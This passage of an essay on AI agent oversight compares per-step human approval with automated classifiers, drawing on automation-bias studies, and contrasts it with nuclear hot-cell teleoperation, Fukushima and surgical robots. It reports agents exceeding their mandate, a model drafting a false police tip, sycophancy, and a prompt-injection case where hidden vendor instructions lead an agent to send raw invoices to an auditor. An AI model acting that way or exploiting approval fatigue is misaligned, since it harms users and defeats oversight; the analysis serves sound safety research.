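If these systems had only been able to answer, the first would have produced plans for a break-in and the second a false statement. A person would still have had to carry out the attack or send the tip.

The harm from AI that only answers is less dramatic and harder to count. Bengio and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. They cite 2026 research on how this can harm psychologically vulnerable people when a model validates their dangerous beliefs or plans without good reason. Requiring human approval doesn't prevent this harm, because the person who would have to reject the answer is the one it has misled. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke described a weak version of the same problem in programs that select news to reinforce a reader's existing views.

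Limiting an AI to answering questions removes the danger that it will act on other people's systems unwatched or faster than anyone can follow. It reduces the danger from harmful plans that need human help, because people are slow, can refuse, and sometimes notice partway through that something is wrong. It does very little about flattery, self-fulfilling forecasts, or good advice that becomes harmful when everyone follows it. It also doesn't stop a malicious user who wants a harmful answer and is willing to act on it.

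Armstrong concluded in 2012 that a tool was "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much". He assumed a superintelligence, which might find a plan so attractive that people could not resist it. This verdict is too pessimistic for the systems of 2026. Their known failures include many actions that an ordinary person would have refused to carry out, and preventing the machine from acting alone helps a great deal against those.

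## Can a person who approves each step catch mistakes?

Almost anyone who read the false tip addressed to the Philadelphia police would have refused to send it. An approval rule gives a person the chance to refuse, but she also has to notice that something is wrong. Long before anyone built an AI agent, psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about industrial plants and aircraft where computers had taken over much of the control. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to people, who mainly had to watch the computer and take over when it failed. But people keep a skill by using it, so the more the computer does, the less practised they are when they have to take over. An operator who has spent a year watching a plant run itself has to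 take control when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with having people check a computer's decisions. Companies often use a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster. The person checking can't repeat the calculation, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An engineer does the same when she approves a database command because it resembles the ones she usually sees.

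The machine's latest suggestion also affects what the person approving each step finds acceptable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on a standard scale. For every image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

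| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong, so the figures don't predict how a hospital would do with a real product.

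*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* adds a comparison with no advice, from an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, correct software support reduced the prescribing errors they missed by 38.3%, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. On those figures, software that was right more than about half the time would prevent more errors than it caused. Automation bias is therefore a poor argument against taking a machine's advice, but a much better one against relying on the person who receives the advice to notice when it is wrong.

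People can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and varied how much of the deciding the program did. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves. They had taken in the basic information about as well as people who worked without the program, but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the likely cause was the change from working on a problem to watching the program work on it. An approver in the same position could read every word of a command without seeing what it would do to the customer records.

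### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested approval directly and published the results in August 2026, a week before it made automatic checking the default for many users. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

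Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

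| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second line of defence behind the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it wrongly allowed. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too.

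Testers also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking the fastest from the start.

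With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The conditions of the test are a bigger reason for doubt. Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the comparison to support a change that lets customers leave the agent running for longer. The testers weren't risking their own code or data, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

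The August results also omit how many harmless commands each side stopped, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap. In 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The same post reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. Some of these cases were collected because an employee had refused the action at the time, so attentive people do sometimes stop things that the classifier would allow. Anthropic concedes that for somebody who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

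These limits could considerably shrink the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they are unlikely to reverse it for the average user. They also affect whether an employer should pay for approval. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who caught half of all serious mistakes saved $10 per task and lost $2 through her own errors, which justified the $6 cost of her time. If she caught only 13.6%, she would save $2.72, and her employer would lose money by keeping her.

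### Why people approve

Some people approve steps without checking them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful the longer they used an agent. They clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes, when in a hurry, didn't review a request at all. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about the most powerful kind of command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Refusing an agent's request likewise takes more effort than clicking to approve it, because the person usually has to work out what to do instead.

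Other approvers look but can't see the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. These fall into two overlapping groups. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt told them too little. For example, a prompt might ask to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing software, without showing the code in that file. Approving the command allows whatever code is there to run.

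Seeing the complete command sometimes isn't enough to catch a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't remember how the agent made the file. The same could happen with the customer records, where "Email all customers marked yes" is harmless unless an earlier command changed the blanks to yeses.

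To find out what helps, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. One group saw a conventional short prompt and approved 55.0% of the bad requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the command and approved 43.3%. A third saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps, and approved 32.5%. A fourth saw the same facts as the log but connected in one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approved 24.2%.

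Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising the facts added about 8 points, but the plausible range runs from a gain of 20 points to a loss of 4, so the difference may be due to chance. With the connected display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short prompt, and people refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the connected display did no better than the log.

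In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject every action, described in plain language, and stopped 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a language model let some actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This group stopped 53.9% of the seven.

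| Study | What the approver saw | Bad requests among those shown | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary command prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, connected | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan | Every action, in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
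| Yan | Only the actions a model referred | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

The two smaller studies show much better results than Anthropic's, most likely because bad requests were common and sessions were short. Their participants also only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare and the approver is busy with something else, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in these respects.

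But fatigue and rarity can't fully explain why people approve bad requests. In Yan's last group, most of the requests that people saw were bad, and they still approved 46% of them. Some participants probably liked what the assistant proposed. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68% of the others. About a third still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. On average they spent 8 seconds on each decision.

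### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of single prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex, but the figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9% of them. The 97% looks worrying because of the August test. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they read plans and often want changes, but Anthropic did not report planting dangerous steps in plans to see whether users would find them.

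There are still good reasons to expect users to judge plans better than individual actions. An agent that asks for permission a hundred times may present only a few plans, and it writes them in ordinary sentences. The user can also compare a plan with what she wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that products show the least information in the kinds of requests they make most often. The typical prompt is a raw command on a single line, while plans and file changes get the fullest displays.

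Approving a plan has its own weakness because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues report from the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The invoice example shows how this can fail, since the user could have approved an excellent plan before the agent read the vendor's note. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the folders participants had opened to them.

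So a person should probably approve the plan and the few later actions that would be hard to undo, with the relevant history on the screen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. It states that people cannot approve every action as agents' tasks grow longer, and it recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. In the customer-records example, the engineer would approve a written rule for handling the blanks, and later the deletion of the old database.

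The consensus is also to relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is reasonable, but it raises Bainbridge's problem again. As an agent becomes more reliable, its approver sees fewer mistakes and gets less practice at recognising them.

### Are two better than one?

An approver can be useful without being better than the machine, as long as the two together do better than the machine alone. The best evidence on this from before capable agents arrived is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though the loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Losses appeared mainly when the task was to make a decision, as it is in approval, and combinations did significantly better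 when the task was to create something, such as text.

People working with AI did better than people working alone. A company that measures only whether AI helps its staff could conclude that the partnership works, even though the AI would do better alone.

Newer research often makes the opposite comparison. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems for web and research tasks, including Magentic-UI, whose agents performed better with human involvement than without it. This is good evidence that people can help today's agents, but they help mostly by supplying preferences, correcting a plan or taking over a step, and a person who can only approve or reject a step contributes less.

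Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring approval alone. A system that stops a command when either the tester or the classifier objects catches at least as many dangerous commands as the classifier does, and here it would have caught 0.6 points more. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how many harmless commands people would also refuse. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, every group refused at least 8% of harmless requests, but half of all the requests were bad, and people would probably be less suspicious if fewer were. Vaccaro's result therefore still seems a fair guide to approval, even though most of the experiments behind it used AI that is now obsolete.

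### How overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an approver's attention fades over a long session. They also say that, over months, people who hand their work to an agent practise it less and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. Newcomers may never acquire that knowledge, and without it even an attentive approver can fail to recognise a mistake.

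They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate their systems on signs of user satisfaction, including approvals. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that she can skim. If developers count her approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, which make it harder for the next user to find the faults. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approvals and assume that users gave them carefully.

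The claim about attention has good support from both Anthropic's figures and the interviews. The evidence on skill is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that after three months of AI support, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%. This figure comes from an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, so something else that changed in those three months may explain the drop. The safety report describes research on AI and critical thinking as being at an early stage. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, supported by evidence that people prefer models that flatter them.

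They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent has to authorise actions while keeping track of a plan that is already running. The records of experienced Claude Code users suggest that people do adapt, but mainly by giving up approval of each step and interrupting when they see a problem. That may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that practice makes people better at approving steps.

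### Which remedies have worked

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction. For example, an agent might ask the user to record her own decision before it shows a recommendation, or to state what assumption her approval depends on. They want employers to rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest measuring oversight, for example by planting known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them.

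Researchers have tested whether friction reduces overreliance on AI, though not in long sessions with agents. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that forced people to think first. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave those designs out.

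According to *Check the box!*, people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Teaching them about the bias and telling them to verify the system's output also helped. But crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, which suggests that adding a second approver may not help, at least if both look at the same screen.

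Making the machine more transparent may not help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an automated aid that recommended one of two manoeuvres. When it recommended the worse one, they followed it 60.6% of the time with the transparent version and 51.3% with the ordinary one. The difference could easily be chance, but the study gives no evidence that transparency reduced misplaced trust.

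A more obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Yan had a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet the group stopped only about 40% of the actions that went too far. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the bad actions that those rules referred to them. The groups saw different sets of prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but fewer prompts clearly did not make these people more careful.

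Airports have long tested screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Testing people who approve AI actions in a similar way would also make bad requests less rare, which might keep approvers looking for them. Anthropic's test used a planted command to measure attention, but nobody has shown that planting such commands regularly would improve it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of approvers' performance could become a form of workplace surveillance.

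The best evidence for rotating people between supervision and manual work comes from a 1996 flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants flew the simulator while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. For the first 40 minutes they noticed few failures. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. This suggests that short periods of manual work can restore attention. Whether regular practice would preserve an engineer's ability to judge an agent's code over several years remains untested.

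### The operator's advantage

The operator of a remote arm spends the whole day doing what those participants did for ten minutes. She makes every movement, so she has to know where the arm is and what she wants it to do next. When a part sticks or slips, she finds out because her own movement fails. In an emergency, she doesn't have to switch from watching to working, and her job already exercises the skills she would need.

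A teleoperator can still get tired, and she can make mistakes that a machine would not. She also stays in practice only at the tasks she does by hand. If her employer automates the gripping and leaves her the steering, she will get worse at gripping.

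## Hot cells: a field where the operator stayed

An employer who automates an operator's work one movement at a time may eventually leave her with nothing to do. Advocates of directed tools hope people will stay in control even when machines could manage without them, while Gwern expects competition to push people out. Nuclear hot cells provide the longest record on this question, because people have directed remote arms there since the 1940s.

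### Seven motions and a sense of touch

One early machine from Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne had no master arm, and the operator worked each motion with its own switch. Goertz explains in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that an object can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so a general-purpose arm needs six motions, plus a seventh to grip. The seven controls were hard to use together. When the arm swung round to the far side of its work, for example, the wrist-twist control turned the wrist the wrong way. Operators worked by trial and error, and Argonne stopped developing the design.

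The master-slave arm let the operator make all seven motions at once with her own hand. *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments* (Martin and Hamel, 1984) dates the first mechanical version to 1948, while Sheridan dates it to about 1945. Steel tapes running over or through the shielding wall linked the two arms, and the operator watched through a thick window.

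The tapes carried forces in both directions, so the operator could feel what the remote arm touched. Goertz thought this essential because he saw manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". When the arm turns a crank, for example, the handle can only travel in a circle, but no operator moves her hand in a perfect one. If the arm yields to the handle, it follows the circle, and the operator feels the resistance and corrects her movement. A rigid arm would force the handle off its path and might break it.

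A mechanical arm could reach only the space around the point where it passed through the wall. Goertz's group therefore replaced the tapes with electric motors, one on the master arm and one on the slave arm for each motion. Whenever the two arms were out of line, the motors pushed them back towards each other with equal force. If something blocked the slave arm, the operator felt the master arm resist. Martin and Hamel date the first complete electric version to 1954. Only wires connected the arms, so the operator could be in another room. Later engineers adapted the principle for surgical robots.

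The advantage came partly from touch and partly from the remote arm moving in the same directions as the master. Goertz's group also tried turning the remote arm out of line with the master. Operators had no trouble when it was only higher, lower or to one side. But when its directions of motion differed from the master's by about 30 degrees, they started making the wrong movement first and then correcting it, and the work took considerably longer, even though they could still feel every contact.

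### Eight hours for an hour's work

Even a good master-slave arm is slow. Goertz cited measurements by an Air Force laboratory in which remote handling took 6 to 10 times as long as direct handling, and about 8 times on average. He thought even this was optimistic, because the testers had chosen jobs the arm could do, and it could not have finished many others "in an infinite period of time".

Martin and Hamel compare several kinds of control:

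| Control | Time compared with working by hand |
|---|---|
| Two arms with force feedback | 8 times |
| One arm with force feedback | 16 times |
| Joystick, without force feedback | 60 to 80 times |
| Switches, without force feedback | 500 times |

The last figure may be too pessimistic for ordinary laboratory work. Goertz estimated that switch-controlled arms were about ten times slower than master-slave arms, which would make them about 80 times slower than hands. The table also can't show how much of the difference is due to force feedback, because switches and joysticks also removed the match between the operator's movements and the arm's.

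The figure of 8 has better support. *The Advancement of Remote Systems Technology* (Feldman and Hamel, 1984) reports that experienced operators at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using electric arms and television, took 8.3 times as long as they would have by hand. Inexperienced operators took 12 times as long. The ratios rose to 23 and 39 for jobs that also involved a lot of work with cranes and other equipment.

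When remote work takes eight times as long as hands-on work, a one-hour repair takes a full working day. Plant owners accepted this because the alternative was to send people in protective clothing into the radiation, or to shut down and clean the cell until they could enter safely. Feldman and Hamel reviewed forty years of nuclear plants and concluded that fully remote plants had done better than those designed for human entry, operationally and environmentally.

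### Moving, then waiting

Unlike hot-cell operators, people controlling machines in space had to work with a delay. A signal to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five or six seconds, so the operator sees the result of each movement that much later.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without being told to, dealt with the delay by making a movement, waiting to see the result, and then making the next. They did this so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people performed it without one.

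Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test on a full Argonne arm with its force feedback switched off. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate over a peg while watching on a television screen. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running video tape at 7.5 inches per second from a recording head to a playback head 26.25 inches away.

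His operators also moved and waited, and they completed the tasks. The time they needed rose in proportion to the number of waits, and the delay did most harm to the final positioning, where they needed the greatest precision. As a rough illustration, a task that takes 20 seconds without a delay and needs eight separate movements would take

20 + 8 × 3.5 = 48 seconds

with Black's delay, and 68 seconds with a six-second delay to the Moon.

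Sheridan writes that theory and experiment both show that force feedback fails when it reaches the operator's hand late. She feels a push from a contact that happened seconds ago, and her hand gives way, which sends the arm a movement she didn't intend. One partial remedy is to draw a stick figure over the delayed picture to show where the arm should be by now, so that she can make several movements before she has to stop and check.

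Supervisory control was the more thorough remedy because the operator waits less often when the machine runs a stored routine. When an AI agent stops for approval, the machine waits for the person instead. Approving a whole plan at once also saves time by reducing the number of waits.

Engineers gave space machines some autonomy because operators could not overcome the signal delay. A hot-cell operator sits a few metres from her work, or perhaps in a nearby building, and the signal reaches her almost at once, so delay never created a need for autonomy there.

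### A robot for the bottles and an operator for the repairs

By the 1980s, engineers wanted to bring some factory automation into nuclear work. Martin and Hamel explain that industrial robots and remote arms had developed separately because they served different purposes. Industrial robots were meant to increase output per dollar of labour, so their makers aimed for speed, precision and a low price, and gave them simple tasks in orderly surroundings. The makers of remote arms wanted to reproduce a person's movements faithfully in places where nobody knew what might go wrong. Martin and Hamel expected the two technologies to converge on machines that could work alone or under a person's direct control.

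Feldman and Grant's laboratory, Oak Ridge, had a large program to develop equipment for reprocessing, the chemical treatment that recovers usable material from spent nuclear fuel. Its main design was for a plant that would run for 30 years with no planned human entry. Their 1987 paper, *Remote Maintenance for a New Generation of Hot Cells*, describes how the work was divided.

A robot vehicle would collect samples of the liquids in the plant. It received a list of locations by radio, drove along a track to each one, exchanged a full bottle for an empty one, and returned to its base to recharge. This was possible because the engineers had put the equipment in standard racks, with every sampling point at the same height. The robot also made the plant safer, because earlier plants had piped samples out of the cell, which exposed workers to radiation and gave thieves a possible way to remove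 nuclear material.

Repairs were still done by two human operators sitting side by side, one moving the master arms and the other controlling the cameras and cranes. Computers could help by keeping the arms away from obstacles or pointing the cameras, and Feldman and Hamel suggested that computers might also change the arm's tools automatically. But nobody proposed letting a robot find and fix a leaking pipe by itself.

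The prototypes worked, but the plant was delayed because there seemed to be little need for the breeder reactors whose fuel it would treat. The plan therefore shows which jobs engineers in the 1980s thought they could automate, but not which jobs working reprocessing plants automate now. Fusion researchers made a similar choice. According to Martin and Hamel, the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor, was preparing to use Italian master-slave arms for maintenance.

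Sheridan observed later in the decade that master-slave arms had outwardly changed little in forty years. Cameras and computers had improved much faster.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The hardest remote work today is at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. They contain about 880 tonnes of debris, a mixture of melted fuel and other material. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that the plant's owner, TEPCO, had removed about 0.9 grams of it by October 2026, or roughly one part in a billion.

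TEPCO collected these samples in November 2024 and April 2025 with a telescopic device that workers had to adjust by hand on site. Problems with its cameras and the order of its pipes delayed the first attempt by several months, according to The Independent. For the next stage, engineers spent years developing a 22-metre robotic arm, which entered the Unit 2 reactor on 2 October 2026. Its first job is to cut away rails and cables and map the inside. TEPCO expects to collect several more grams of debris in 2027.

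TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) shows how much of this work is automated. The arm has to pass through an opening with only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare. Engineers practised the route on full-size models and stored the successful movements in a program. Instead of steering the arm by hand, an operator in a remote control room runs the program with a mouse while checking the angle of each joint, the camera images and a virtual model of the reactor.

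The program moves the arm more reliably than a hand could, but people chose and tested every movement beforehand, and a person still directs the machine as it works. When an AI agent writes its own commands, its user may be seeing each step for the first time.

A second machine with two arms changes the tools and cameras on the long arm and packs the debris into containers. Operators control it by hand from a distance. Feldman and Hamel named tool changing as a good candidate for automation in 1984, but 42 years later operators at Fukushima still do it manually.

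They also do it for a task that hardly varies. In June 2026 TEPCO began emptying the Unit 2 fuel pool, which holds 615 fuel assemblies. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) reports that a remotely controlled crane moves the assemblies one by one into a transport container. TEPCO started with the 28 unused assemblies because an accident with those would be less dangerous.

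The operators may soon get more help. The Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on autonomous, AI-controlled robots, according to Japanese press reports cited in Kim (2026), *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. The robots under consideration include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. Japan's economy ministry is already funding a related project to reduce dependence on skilled operators, according to a press release summarised in Washinmura (2026).

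### Why the operator stayed

Much of the work in a hot cell is unpredictable. Sheridan thought the same of many tasks in space, which he considered too uncertain for a programmed machine or too rare to justify building a special one. Under the Oak Ridge plan, engineers likewise automated the handling of bottles, which were always in the same place, and left repairs to people. But variety can't be the whole explanation for keeping operators, because the fuel pool work involved moving 615 similar objects, the kind of job that factories gave to robots decades ago.

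A factory robot may repeat its task millions of times, so its owner can recover the cost of programming and testing it. Nuclear operators need only a few copies of most machines, and often just one. In 1984 only two American companies sold complete master-slave systems, and small production runs kept their prices high. IRID, the Japanese institute that developed the Fukushima arm, had worked on the project since 2017 (IRID, 2026). When the cost of automation is spread over so few jobs, it is often cheaper to pay an operator.

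Mistakes can also be extremely expensive. TEPCO's plans for the long arm cover the failure of its motors, its cameras and the machine that maintains it. If the tip jams, operators may have to cut it off, which would end the investigation. In July 2026 a brake in one of the arm's joints would not release, but the arm was still in its box outside the reactor. A plant owner facing risks like these bears much of the loss itself, so it has good reason to be cautious and keep somebody present who can stop and think.

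Finally, TEPCO has no competitor that could take its business by cleaning up Fukushima faster. The work has deadlines and political pressure, but a six-month delay doesn't bankrupt the company. In high-frequency trading, Gwern's example, a firm that waited eight times as long as its rivals would lose nearly every trade.

These four conditions reinforced one another, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. A simpler explanation for most of the period is that no machine could do the repairs without a person, so nobody in the 1950s had to decide against automating them. When a machine could do part of the work well, as with the sample bottles and the route into the Fukushima reactor, engineers usually automated that part. The record is therefore good evidence that remote control can remain practical for decades, but much weaker evidence that people will keep it once a capable autonomous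 machine is available.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

Varied work protects people less from being replaced by AI agents than it did from being replaced by industrial robots. A robot needed a new program for each new job, but a person can give an agent an unfamiliar task in a sentence. Variety no longer prevents a company from using an agent, but it remains a reason to supervise one, because unusual cases still cause mistakes, such as the blank answers in the customer records.

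Low volume is also less of an obstacle to automation with AI agents. A company that moves its customer records only once in ten years would never have paid for a robot to do it. But the developer of a general AI model spreads the model's cost over millions of customers with different tasks, so the company pays only for the hours the agent works.

Errors can do serious harm in some uses of AI, such as controlling power grids, treating patients and permanently deleting important data. The hot-cell example is encouraging for these uses, particularly if the owner would pay for the damage. Mistakes in most office work do less harm, and a company that passes the cost of mistakes on to its customers has less reason to be careful than TEPCO has with its only robotic arm.

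The condition that most clearly fails is the absence of rivals, because companies that develop AI compete with one another, and so do most of their customers. Courts, tax offices and some other public bodies may meet this condition, though they still face pressure from budgets and queues.

Even without rivals, the pressure to automate can grow. TEPCO plans to begin large-scale debris removal in fiscal 2037. If removing all 880 tonnes then took thirty years, it would need to extract about 80 kilograms a day, compared with a few grams in the present trials. Skilled operators might be scarce at that rate. If the consortium's robots could cut and remove debris reliably by then, TEPCO would have to decide whether a person should still direct each cut.

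## Surgical robots: remote operation under rising automation

Surgeons operate remote machines on a far larger scale than nuclear operators do. The da Vinci, which the California company Intuitive Surgical introduced in the late 1990s, has robotic arms that hold a camera and instruments inside the patient while a surgeon controls them from a console a few metres away. A small market and little competition helped keep human operators in control of hot-cell work, but surgeons perform millions of robotic operations a year, and several companies sell rival robots. Surgery is therefore a better test of whether people keep control in a large, competitive market.

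### How a hand moves an instrument

The surgeon looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from the camera and holds a small handle in each hand. Sensors measure how the handles move, and a computer adjusts these measurements before sending them to the motors that drive the instruments.

One adjustment makes the movements smaller. At a setting of 3 to 1, moving the hand three centimetres moves the instrument one. Another removes tremor. Everybody's hands shake slightly, at around ten cycles per second, while deliberate movements in surgery are much slower, so a filter can weaken the fast movements and leave the slow ones almost unchanged. A simple filter with a cut-off frequency c multiplies a movement of frequency f by

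1 / √(1 + (f/c)²)

With a cut-off of 5 cycles per second, for example, the filter keeps 98% of a movement at one cycle per second but only 45% of a tremor at ten. Scaling at 3 to 1 then leaves the tremor at 15% of its original size. The filter also delays the movement, here by about 0.03 seconds.

Ordinary keyhole instruments pivot where they enter the body, so the tip goes left when the surgeon moves the handle right. The da Vinci's computer removes this reversal. Goertz's operators made wrong first movements when the remote arm's directions differed from their own by only 30 degrees, so the correction probably helps a lot. A rigid instrument in a fixed opening also loses two of the six ways a free object can move (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). A small wrist near the tip of most da Vinci instruments restores both.

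For most of its history, the da Vinci lacked force feedback to the operator's hand, which Goertz thought essential. Surgeons learned to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. The da Vinci 5, launched in 2024, can provide some force feedback, but earlier models succeeded without it. A good picture and instrument movements that closely match the surgeon's can apparently make up for much of the missing touch, at least with soft tissue that visibly changes shape.

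The computer changes the size and smoothness of a movement, but the surgeon decides where each instrument goes.

### Operating across an ocean

In robotic surgery, the surgeon and the patient are usually in the same room, but they don't have to be. On 7 September 2001, Jacques Marescaux in New York removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg, using a robot called Zeus. The operation took 54 minutes and had no complications. On average, he saw the result of each movement 155 milliseconds after making it. His team had found in earlier tests that surgeons could work safely with delays of up to about 330 milliseconds.

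This delay is tiny compared with those in space work. The 20-second task that took 68 seconds with the delay of a link to the Moon would take about 21 seconds with Marescaux's delay, even if he waited for the result of every movement.

Greater distances on Earth wouldn't add much delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal could go to the opposite side of the planet and back, a trip of 40,000 kilometres, in 0.2 seconds. Real cables take longer routes, and processing the video adds time, but the total delay can stay close to what surgeons tolerate. In June 2025, Vipul Patel operated from Florida on a man with prostate cancer in Angola.

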